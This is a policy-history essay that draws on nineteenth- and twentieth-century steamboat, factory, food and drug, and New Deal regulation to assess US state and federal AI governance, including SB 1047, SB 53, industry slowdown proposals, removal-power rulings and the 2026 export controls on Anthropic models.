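On July 28, 1852, the *Henry Clay* was racing another boat down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. At least seventy people died in the wreck. Lindsey infers that an inspector must have thought two lifeboats enough, but the 1838 lifeboat rule applied only at sea and on certain lakes, so the law seems to have required none on the Hudson.

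An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports more than 700 deaths in seven boiler explosions in the eight months before Congress acted. But the rates in Langlois and colleagues' data imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. The higher count may include other waters or other kinds of accident.

The same data help explain why the public was so angry. The western rivers had 14 explosions in 1838 and 16 in 1852. People were travelling more than three times as far by steamboat by then, so the risk per mile had fallen by two-thirds, but newspaper readers saw as many disasters as before.

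In August 1852 the U.S. Congress changed how steamboat inspectors were chosen and what they did. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors. In each main port, the supervising inspector, the customs collector and the federal judge chose one inspector for hulls and one for boilers, and the Treasury Secretary had to approve them. The government now paid the inspectors, as many western steamboat owners had asked.

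The inspectors also tested each boiler once a year by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. The act set a standard of 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler of a given size and thickness. It also required plugs that melted when a boiler overheated, licences for pilots and engineers, and a life-preserver or float for every passenger. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach if they thought it necessary. As a concession to owners, Congress dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

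Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 act and a large one from the 1852 act. Between 1853 and 1860, explosions per mile travelled averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The gap was widest in 1853 and had narrowed by 1860. With only 36 years of data, the 1852 act's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes, such as a new pump that fed the boilers while a boat was docked, which spread in the years just before it passed. But the drop fits 1852 better than any other year they tried.

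They also suggest that government research may have saved more lives than regulation did. The Patent Office reprinted 10,000 copies of much of the Franklin Institute's work in 1849. But they do not measure its effect, and they credit much of the later drop to the pressure test, which the law made compulsory.

Expert officials could still choose badly. The Treasury introduced Evans's safety guard, a controversial device that *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats as a failure.

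### The *Sultana* and the act of 1871

The 1852 act left out many vessels. In 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* listed ferries, tugs, towing boats and all steamers under 150 tons among the exceptions. The act also did not ban racing.

The worst disaster, however, involved a boat that the law did cover. On April 27, 1865, the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 died. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch one of its boilers without more extensive repairs, but gave in to the crew. The contracts for moving the soldiers also rewarded overloading. Stricter construction standards would not have helped much, because people were ignoring the existing standards.

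Congress took almost six years to respond. The act of 1871 put inspection under a national Steamboat Inspection Service, which had uniform qualifications for inspectors and could write safety rules and investigate accidents. Captains and mates now needed licences too, and inspectors could limit the number of passengers. Congress had already introduced some central control in 1852, though Lindsey treats the 1871 act as its start. The 1871 act mattered most because it let one body correct local inspectors and update the rules without a new statute.

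He also writes that steamboat safety needed no further massive reform. But in 1904 more than a thousand people died when the *General Slocum* burned in New York, a few weeks after a federal inspector had passed the ship. A central service made consistent enforcement possible, but its staff still had to inspect ships properly.

### Britain's factory inspectors

Britain took longer to create inspectors. An 1802 act limited apprentices in cotton mills to twelve hours of work a day, and relied on local magistrates to appoint a clergyman and a justice of the peace as unpaid visitors. In 1819 Parliament banned children under nine from cotton mills and limited the hours of those under sixteen, but it left enforcement to magistrates, who were often friends or relatives of the mill owners.

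The Factory Act of 1833 finally created four full-time inspectors, who could enter mills, question workers, make regulations and impose fines. Four men could not watch some 3,000 mills closely, but the government paid them, so they did not depend on the owners for their income. Parliament could learn from their regular reports to the government where employers were evading the law.

For the first three decades, Britain had safety rules but almost nobody to enforce them. The United States had inspectors from the start but made them depend on the people they inspected.

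### What the food and drug laws of 1906 left out

Industry sometimes wanted the public to pay for inspection. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and Congress responded with the Meat Inspection Act, which put federal inspectors in the plants. The largest packers opposed the law at first, but supported it once they saw that inspection could restore trust in their meat, provided that taxpayers paid for it. Smaller packers found the new requirements harder to meet. The inspectors worked alongside company staff every day, which gave them excellent access but also made it easier for the industry to influence them.

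The Pure Food and Drug Act, passed the same year, was weaker. It dealt mainly with a product's contents and label. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that it did not prohibit false claims about what a medicine could cure. Three years later the Court required the government to show that an added substance could make the food itself harmful. Officials had hoped they would only have to show that the substance was poisonous. The act did not require manufacturers to test a drug before selling it, and it did not cover cosmetics or medical devices.

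In 1912 Congress banned fraudulent claims about cures, but it did not require companies to test drugs for safety. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a toxic liquid and sold it as an "elixir", killing more than a hundred people. Officials could seize the medicine only because it was mislabeled, since an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

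### Britain's red flag

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the usual example of a safety law that was too strict. It required any self-propelled vehicle on a public road to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns.

Parliament set strict limits on steam traction engines because they could weigh fourteen tons, frightened horses and had already caused fatal accidents. Coach operators and railways, which competed with the engines, also lobbied for the limits. One MP objected that slow engines would obstruct traffic more than fast ones, and thought that in London ten miles an hour might be better than two.

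An 1878 act still required someone to walk in front of the vehicle, but at a shorter distance and without the flag. By the 1890s the same rules applied to motor cars weighing about a ton. In 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles from the requirement and raised their speed limit to fourteen miles an hour.

The Red Flag Acts probably held back British car makers for up to ten years. Critics have long claimed that the acts lost Britain a thirty-year lead in motoring. Lindsey repeats the charge, but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond the scope of his article. Thirty years is implausible because Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built their first petrol vehicles in Germany in 1885 and 1886, so for its first twenty years the law had no petrol cars to delay. Even in the United States, which had no national speed limit, the first firm to make cars in any number, Duryea, began selling them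 only in 1896. The law may also have discouraged lighter steam carriages before petrol cars existed, but that is harder to judge.

The law's main defect was that Parliament wrote one rule for every vehicle and gave nobody the power to relax it for safer ones. The steamboat service had a similar power after 1871.

### Lindsey's case against SB 1047

Lindsey uses these episodes to criticise SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It would have required developers to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut a model down, and it would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the law.

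His best argument is about how the bill defined the models it covered. Like the drug law of 1906, the bill focused more on what went into a product than on what the product did. A model was covered only if it passed both a computing threshold and a cost threshold, and training was getting cheaper. He cites a forecast that the cost of 10²⁶ calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, when a developer could pass the computing threshold but spend too little to be covered. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained with only about 3 percent of the threshold amount of computing and outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

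Some of his other lessons conflict. He faults the bill for leaving details to officials, as Congress did in 1838, but also for rigid definitions, like those of 1865. The steamboat history suggests a way to reconcile these criticisms. Leaving details to officials caused trouble in 1838 because each inspector decided alone, without a reliable test or a supervisor, and lived on fees from the owners. Congress delegated a great deal in 1871 as well, so delegation itself was not the problem. The California board's staff and independence would have determined whether it was more like the inspectors of 1838 or the service of 1871.

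The bill's final version required an annual outside audit from 2026, contrary to Lindsey's further claim that it relied on developers to assess themselves. But the developer would have hired the auditor, so the auditor's incentive would have resembled the one created by the five-dollar fee.

### The state laws that followed

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It replaced the training-cost test with one based on revenue. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Cheaper training therefore no longer exempts a developer by itself, although an efficient model like DeepSeek R1 would still fall below the computing threshold. Covered companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, within 15 days in most cases. They must also send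 that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

The state doesn't inspect models, and officials mostly see what companies send them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with these duties. This is like letting a steamboat owner examine his own boiler and publish his opinion of it, then pay a fine if he breaks his promises or lies about them.

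New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states already require published safety frameworks and model reports, and proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

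Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit, which is closer to the regular inspection of steamboats. Its value will depend on what auditors can examine and who chooses them. Two California measures deal with the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have brought legal protection in some injury lawsuits, giving developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. The public would have had a record of who the auditors were, which it lacked for the steamboat inspectors of 1838.

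These laws have an advantage over Alabama's steamboat act of 1826, because a developer that sells the same model everywhere will probably follow one safety framework everywhere. One state can therefore affect the developer's conduct nationally, unless Congress overrides the state's law. But none of these laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet, because nobody yet has a test for AI comparable to the cold-water test for boilers. The states may have been right to start with disclosure. The danger is that they will treat an auditor's signature as proof of safety before anyone knows what the auditor should test.

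### Why the potters asked for a law

Some companies want stricter rules than they could afford to adopt alone. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's old firm, asked the government to restrict child labour in their industry. In their petition, which Karl Marx quoted in *Capital*, the firms said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent the evils they deplored, and concluded that "some legislative enactment is wanted".

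Suppose a crate of plates costs 95 pence to make and sells for 100, and replacing young children with adults adds 10 pence to the cost. A firm that does this alone loses 5 pence on every crate. If every firm has to do it, they can all raise the price without losing customers to a competitor that still employs young children. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864.

Savage Minds' *AI Regulation and the Intelligence Curse* applies the same reasoning to AI companies, each of which may lose business if it spends more time on safety than its rivals do. The essay also gives reasons not to overstate the employers' role in factory reform. Friedrich Engels wrote that most manufacturers had fought the early Factory Acts, which workers and campaigners forced on them. Large firms accepted the acts later, when they found that common rules hurt their smaller competitors more.

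### Slowing AI together

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a similar problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that commercial pressure can cause "a race to the bottom" just as AI is starting to speed up its own development. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

His first step is for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They would examine how models are trained, check whether the company keeps its promises and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is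 for their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. A company can admit evaluators without losing many customers, but if it slows down alone it could lose them to competitors, as a potter could by giving up child labour when others did not.

American companies may not be free to slow down together. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a slowdown as an agreement to limit output or innovation, in breach of the Sherman Act. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies may want more than that, since Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that they have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would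 cover a coordinated slowdown.

Officials have mostly replied that cooperation on safety is already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that lets competitors exchange technical information about cyber threats but does not necessarily protect agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Both sides could be right, since sharing information about an attack carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay a product.

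Lawyers also disagree about the slowdown itself. In Clubic's French report *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the former Justice Department official David Lawrence argues that preventing a catastrophe ultimately increases output, and that the law permits restrictions needed for legitimate cooperation. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made their position harder to defend by describing the slowdown as the goal, when they could have proposed common safety procedures and treated delayed releases as a consequence.

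The report also describes how European carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies with a broad exemption could make the same kind of agreement about safety, so any waiver should cover only agreements to do more than the law requires.

The potters' solution avoids much of this difficulty, because companies can obey a statute without making an agreement with one another. A statute would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei himself calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. An antitrust waiver is therefore most useful as a temporary measure. It could help willing companies until Congress acts, but it could also reduce the pressure on Congress.

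### The suspicion of self-interest

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez of the smaller AI company Cohere objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

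Amodei replied in Fortune (2026) that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies down. This is a fair answer if the rules do what he says. The potters' petition helped children whatever the firms hoped to gain, and the big meatpackers got a law that served them well but also put inspectors in their plants. It makes more sense to ask which companies a rule would burden. A rule that applies only to the most expensive or most capable models would fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals. A slowdown agreement could protect the current leaders even if it exempted small companies, because any company that had to join while behind would find it harder to catch up.

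The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives Accenture a strong reason to keep its client happy, just as the five-dollar fee gave steamboat inspectors a reason to please theirs. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's own proposals for legislation would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would create a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. These rules would settle how evaluators are chosen but leave open who pays them. A public fund or a levy on the whole industry would be safer than a contract with one developer.

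Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators working under a voluntary commitment can report that a company has broken its promises, but they cannot make it stop training a model.

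## How the US constitution blocked and then accepted new regulation

Congress could pass a law letting AI evaluators stop a training run, but a court might refuse to enforce it, because judges can strike down statutes that conflict with the US constitution. Between 1905 and 1937 the Supreme Court used this power against several of the main attempts to rebuild economic law for an industrial country. After 1937 it largely stopped doing so, although nobody had amended the relevant parts of the constitution.

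### Bakers and chicken sellers

In 1895 New York's legislature voted unanimously to limit bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner in Utica, received a $50 fine for breaking the limit and appealed. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905) the Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away liberty "without due process of law", and the majority held that this liberty included a baker's freedom to agree to longer hours. A state could restrict that freedom to protect health, but the majority did not think baking was dangerous enough. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the majority relied on an economic theory that much of the country did not accept.

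The Court upheld some labor laws, including a limit on women's working hours in 1908 and a ten-hour day in Oregon's factories in 1917. But legislators could not be sure which laws would survive, and in 1923 the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia.

Congress faced a further limit because it could regulate commerce "among the several States", but the Court usually treated manufacturing and mining as local. In 1918 the Court therefore struck down a federal law that kept goods made by children out of interstate trade. Congress then taxed firms that employed children, and the Court struck down the tax too. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would let it regulate child labor, but by 1937 only 28 of the required 36 states had approved it.

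In 1933, with about a quarter of the workforce unemployed, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act. It let trade associations write "codes of fair competition" covering wages, hours and sales practices, which became law when President Franklin Roosevelt approved them. Prosecutors charged the Schechter brothers, who sold kosher poultry in Brooklyn, with breaking the wage and hour rules in their industry's code, letting customers pick individual chickens, and selling a chicken unfit to eat.

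All nine justices sided with the brothers in May 1935. They held that Congress had let the president and the trade associations make law without giving them a standard to follow, and that the brothers' sales to local butchers affected interstate commerce only indirectly. Congress could meet the first objection by drafting its statutes more carefully, but the second threatened almost any national labour law.

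### What the Wagner Act gave unions

The act of 1933 had promised workers the right to organise but gave them little help in using it. Less than six weeks after the *Schechter* ruling, Roosevelt signed the National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act after the senator who sponsored it. Employers could no longer fire workers for joining a union, set up a union that management controlled, or refuse to bargain with a union that most of their workers had chosen. These protections did not cover farm or domestic workers. A three-member board ran the elections in which workers chose a union. It could also order an employer to take back a fired worker and pay the lost wages, although it had to ask a federal appeals court to enforce the order.

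Workers who could sustain a strike already had de facto power, but they lost it if the strike collapsed or the company dismissed the organisers. The Wagner Act gave them de jure power that could outlast a strike. Many employers ignored the Act at first. Lawyers for the American Liberty League, a group that opposed Roosevelt's policies, had published an opinion that it was unconstitutional, and after *Schechter* it seemed reasonable to expect the Supreme Court to agree.

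Jones & Laughlin, a large steel company, fired ten union members at its plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and argued that Congress had no power over manufacturing. On April 12, 1937, the Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the company brought ore from its own mines and shipped steel across the country, so a strike at Aliquippa would immediately disrupt interstate commerce. On the same day, the Court applied the act to a much smaller clothing maker in Virginia.

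Some large companies had given in before the ruling. General Motors recognised the car workers' union in February 1937 after strikers occupied its plants in Flint, Michigan, and U.S. Steel signed an agreement in March. The ruling mattered more at companies that could defeat a strike. Several smaller steel firms defeated one that summer, but the board later ordered them to reinstate strikers, and they recognised the union in 1941 and 1942. American unions had fewer than four million members in 1935 and about fourteen million in 1945. This growth was not all due to the courts, since war production contributed a good deal to it.

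### The timing of the West Coast Hotel vote

Two weeks before the Jones & Laughlin ruling, the Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid, had sued for about $216 in unpaid wages. Justice Owen Roberts provided the fifth vote, although he had voted to strike down a similar New York law the year before.

In between, Roosevelt had asked Congress to let him appoint one additional justice for each justice over seventy who did not retire, up to six. Roberts's change of vote became jokingly known as "the switch in time that saved nine". Many people concluded that he had switched to save the Court, but the dates make that motive harder to believe.

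| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1, 1936 | The Court strikes down New York's minimum wage, with Roberts in the majority |
| November 3, 1936 | Roosevelt wins 46 of 48 states |
| December 19, 1936 | The justices split 4–4 in private on Washington's minimum wage, and Roberts votes to uphold it |
| February 5, 1937 | Roosevelt announces his plan to add justices |
| February 6, 1937 | Justice Harlan Stone, back from an illness, casts the fifth vote for the minimum wage |
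| February 10–11, 1937 | The Court hears the Jones & Laughlin case |
| March 29, 1937 | The Court announces *West Coast Hotel* |

Roberts had therefore voted for the minimum wage seven weeks before anyone outside a small circle knew of the plan. The fullest account of the vote is a memorandum he wrote in 1945, when his reputation was at stake, but Hughes also wrote in his private notes that the plan had no effect.

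Politics may still have influenced Roberts's December vote. He cast it six weeks after a landslide election, and politicians had been discussing ways to curb the Court since 1935. The date of that vote also doesn't rule out that Roosevelt's plan influenced the Jones & Laughlin decision, because the justices heard that case the week after he announced the plan.

### An amendment nobody wrote down

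Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, argues in *We the People* that Americans changed their constitution in the 1930s without using its amendment procedure. In his account, such a change begins when one branch of government blocks a reform that the others support, as the Supreme Court did in 1935 and 1936. The reformers take the dispute to the voters and win decisively. They then threaten the blocking branch, and it gives way. Later elections and appointments confirm the result, until judges of both parties treat it as settled.

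Ackerman finds earlier examples of irregular change. The convention that wrote the constitution in 1787 ignored the amendment rules then in force. After the Civil War, Congress made southern states approve the Fourteenth Amendment before it would readmit their representatives.

Barry Cushman's *Rethinking the New Deal Court* (1998) gives a rival explanation, that legal doctrine was already changing. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), Roberts himself had written the opinion that let New York fix the price of milk. If a state could set that price in the public interest, it was hard to explain why it could not set a minimum wage. Cushman also thinks Congress and the government's lawyers learned from their defeats. They based the Wagner Act on older rulings about interstate commerce and chose better cases to test it.

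Roberts's vote against New York's minimum wage in June 1936, two years after *Nebbia*, is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Roberts later said that New York's lawyers had not asked the Court to overrule its 1923 decision against a minimum wage law, but had argued that their law was different, and that he did not accept this argument. But the state's petition had suggested that the Court should reconsider the 1923 decision. Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn, in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?* (2010), analysed the justices' votes over ten terms and found that Roberts moved sharply to the left in the term that began in late 1936 and later moved back. Gradual legal development doesn't explain this pattern very well.

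Ho and Quinn also found that Roosevelt's appointments account for most of the Court's lasting change. The Senate blocked his plan to add justices in July 1937, but older justices retired or died, and by 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine. That year the Court unanimously upheld a federal law on minimum wages and child labour and overruled its 1918 decision. Cushman may well be right about why Roberts voted for the minimum wage, but elections and appointments explain why the change lasted.

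Ackerman's theory has a practical weakness. If the people can amend the constitution without writing the amendment down, nobody can say exactly what they added or when they finished. Later judges can undo such an amendment by denying that it took place, without the approval of three-quarters of the states.

### The settlement of 1946

After 1937 Congress could create powerful agencies, but many lawyers and businesses objected that the same officials could write a rule, prosecute someone for breaking it and judge the case. In 1940 Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have given courts much more control over agencies, and in 1946 Congress passed a compromise, the Administrative Procedure Act.

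The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let agencies keep their powers, but generally required them to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it and explain the final version. In formal hearings, the officials who investigated or prosecuted a case could no longer decide it. People harmed by an agency could ask a court to set aside a decision that was "arbitrary, capricious" or beyond the agency's legal powers. In 1950 the Supreme Court described the act as "a formula upon which opposing social and political forces have come to rest".

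Both business and the Democrats had reasons to accept the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Business wanted protection from the agencies Roosevelt had created. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that Democrats expected to lose the presidency, and that slow procedures and judges appointed by Roosevelt would make it harder for a Republican to reverse their policies.

The compromise in the Administrative Procedure Act had gaps. The act's rulemaking procedures do not apply to military or foreign affairs, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the act does not cover the president.

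### An AI agency under today's Supreme Court

Recent rulings have changed the terms on which Congress could create an AI agency. From 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case concerned a rule that required some herring boats to carry observers and pay them up to about $710 a day, although the statute did not expressly require these boats to pay. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has given it.

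A law that let an AI agency place evaluators inside companies, but did not say who paid them, could lead to the same kind of lawsuit. Congress would also have to say which models the law covered. A fixed threshold like the one in SB 1047 would soon be out of date, so Congress should probably explicitly authorize the agency to update it within stated limits.

*Schechter* also matters for proposals for AI self-regulation, because a law that made an industry body's rules binding would resemble the codes of 1933. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that federal courts have tied the legitimacy of FINRA, the stockbrokers' body, to supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a similar body for AI would probably need a public supervisor to survive a court challenge.

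On the day it decided *Schechter*, the Court also ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could forbid the president to dismiss members of the FTC without good cause. Many later agencies relied on this protection. On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled the decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises executive power. It also held that an agency exercises this power when it carries out a law against private parties, including by writing binding rules, deciding cases or suing companies.

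If an AI regulator had any of these powers, the president could therefore probably dismiss its leaders at will. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would lack. A president close to one developer could remove a commissioner for ordering that developer to delay a model.

Congress still has ways to limit this. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority for a decision, so that at least one member from the other party had to agree. These rules would make it harder to misuse the agency against a company, but they would not stop a president who wanted the agency to do nothing, since he could dismiss members until too few remained to act. Congress would also find it difficult to take power back from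 the agency, because the president could veto the bill. An independent body that only tested models and published the results might be easier to defend in court, but it could not stop a model's release.

### The export controls of June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

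Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed someone had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards and used it to expose a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side, according to David Sacks, a former White House adviser: a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could help make a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government did not publish the letter or its evidence at the time.

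The letter relied on powers over new technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was new to treat either a model or remote access to it as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count as exporting it. A bill to extend the department's powers to remote access had passed the House in January, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

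This was a case of conversion, like the use of copyright claims against deepfakes. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the act of 1946, so using export control law also meant that the department did not have to invite comments and a court could not review the order under the act's usual standards. One of Anthropic's customers sued anyway, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

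Critics, including Ramzanali and Lenhart, call the episode "presidential regulation". The term comes from Meyer and Sitaraman's *Presidential Regulation* (2025), where it means rules that presidents impose directly under their own powers, bypassing both Congress and the agencies. The June letter is not a perfect example, since the Commerce Department issued it under a statute, but it has the features that concern critics: it was quick, it relied on national security, and courts had little chance to examine it.

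Meyer and Sitaraman expect such measures to become more common, partly because Congress is deadlocked and judges have become stricter with ordinary agencies while still deferring to the president on foreign affairs. If so, *Loper Bright* may push regulation towards the procedures with the fewest safeguards. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues that Congress's own decline is the main cause.

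Opponents of heavy regulation also objected. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who warned that unexplained controls would make companies delay new models. The department allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted all restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this volatility weakens AI safety and governance worldwide.

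The letter's advantage was speed, since the government could not have waited months for public comment if Sacks was right. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a process set by statute and based on technical facts. Such a statute could allow emergency orders that expire within weeks unless the agency publishes its reasons and defends them before a judge.

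Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows how much it matters which statute the government uses. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe how the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company asked to exclude its models from fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic sued over both. One judge blocked the designation under the first statute within a month of the announcement and struck it down in August, finding that it violated the company's constitutional rights and the act of 1946. In September an appeals court upheld the designation under the second statute. Even the initial ruling took longer than the 18 days the export controls lasted.

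The Commerce Department has continued to use export law in this way. In November it issued a rule that restricts foreign companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had earlier supported new legislation, apparently assuming that it needed more authority.

### The fight over state AI laws

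Because the president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, state AI laws are more valuable after *Slaughter* to anyone who wants enforcement independent of the White House. The dispute over whether federal law should override those laws therefore matters more as well.

In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure that July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC made a similar objection the following July, when the FTC proposed to declare that federal law implicitly overrides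 laws like Colorado's. EPIC's argument is strong because Congress has passed no general AI law that could conflict with the state laws.

Pressure may weaken or stop state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, the White House told legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state senate, although a House committee had approved it without dissent. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, later unseated a state senator in the June primary with nearly 70 percent of the vote.

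Technology companies want a single national standard. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. The complaint that state requirements can conflict is more convincing. The group's head, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so.

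LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* uses history to argue that Congress should decide conflicts between state and federal law one at a time. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating fares, routes and services but let them keep their laws on lost luggage and airport zoning. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had barred states from regulating wholesale sales of electricity across state lines, Congress put a federal commission in charge of regulating those sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when a power station could serve only customers within a few miles.

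LawAI concludes that Congress should override only narrow categories of state law, and only after deciding what federal rule will replace them. This is persuasive for consumer harms, which will vary and are hard to predict. But waiting can leave an activity unregulated. After the main ruling against state control of wholesale electricity in 1927, no government could regulate those sales for eight years. Training a frontier model was also never a local activity, as early electricity was, so the case for federal control from the start is stronger. LawAI itself accepts that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

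Congress has moved some way towards this position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House plan to override state AI laws for three years. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but leave them free to protect children and to regulate companies that use AI.

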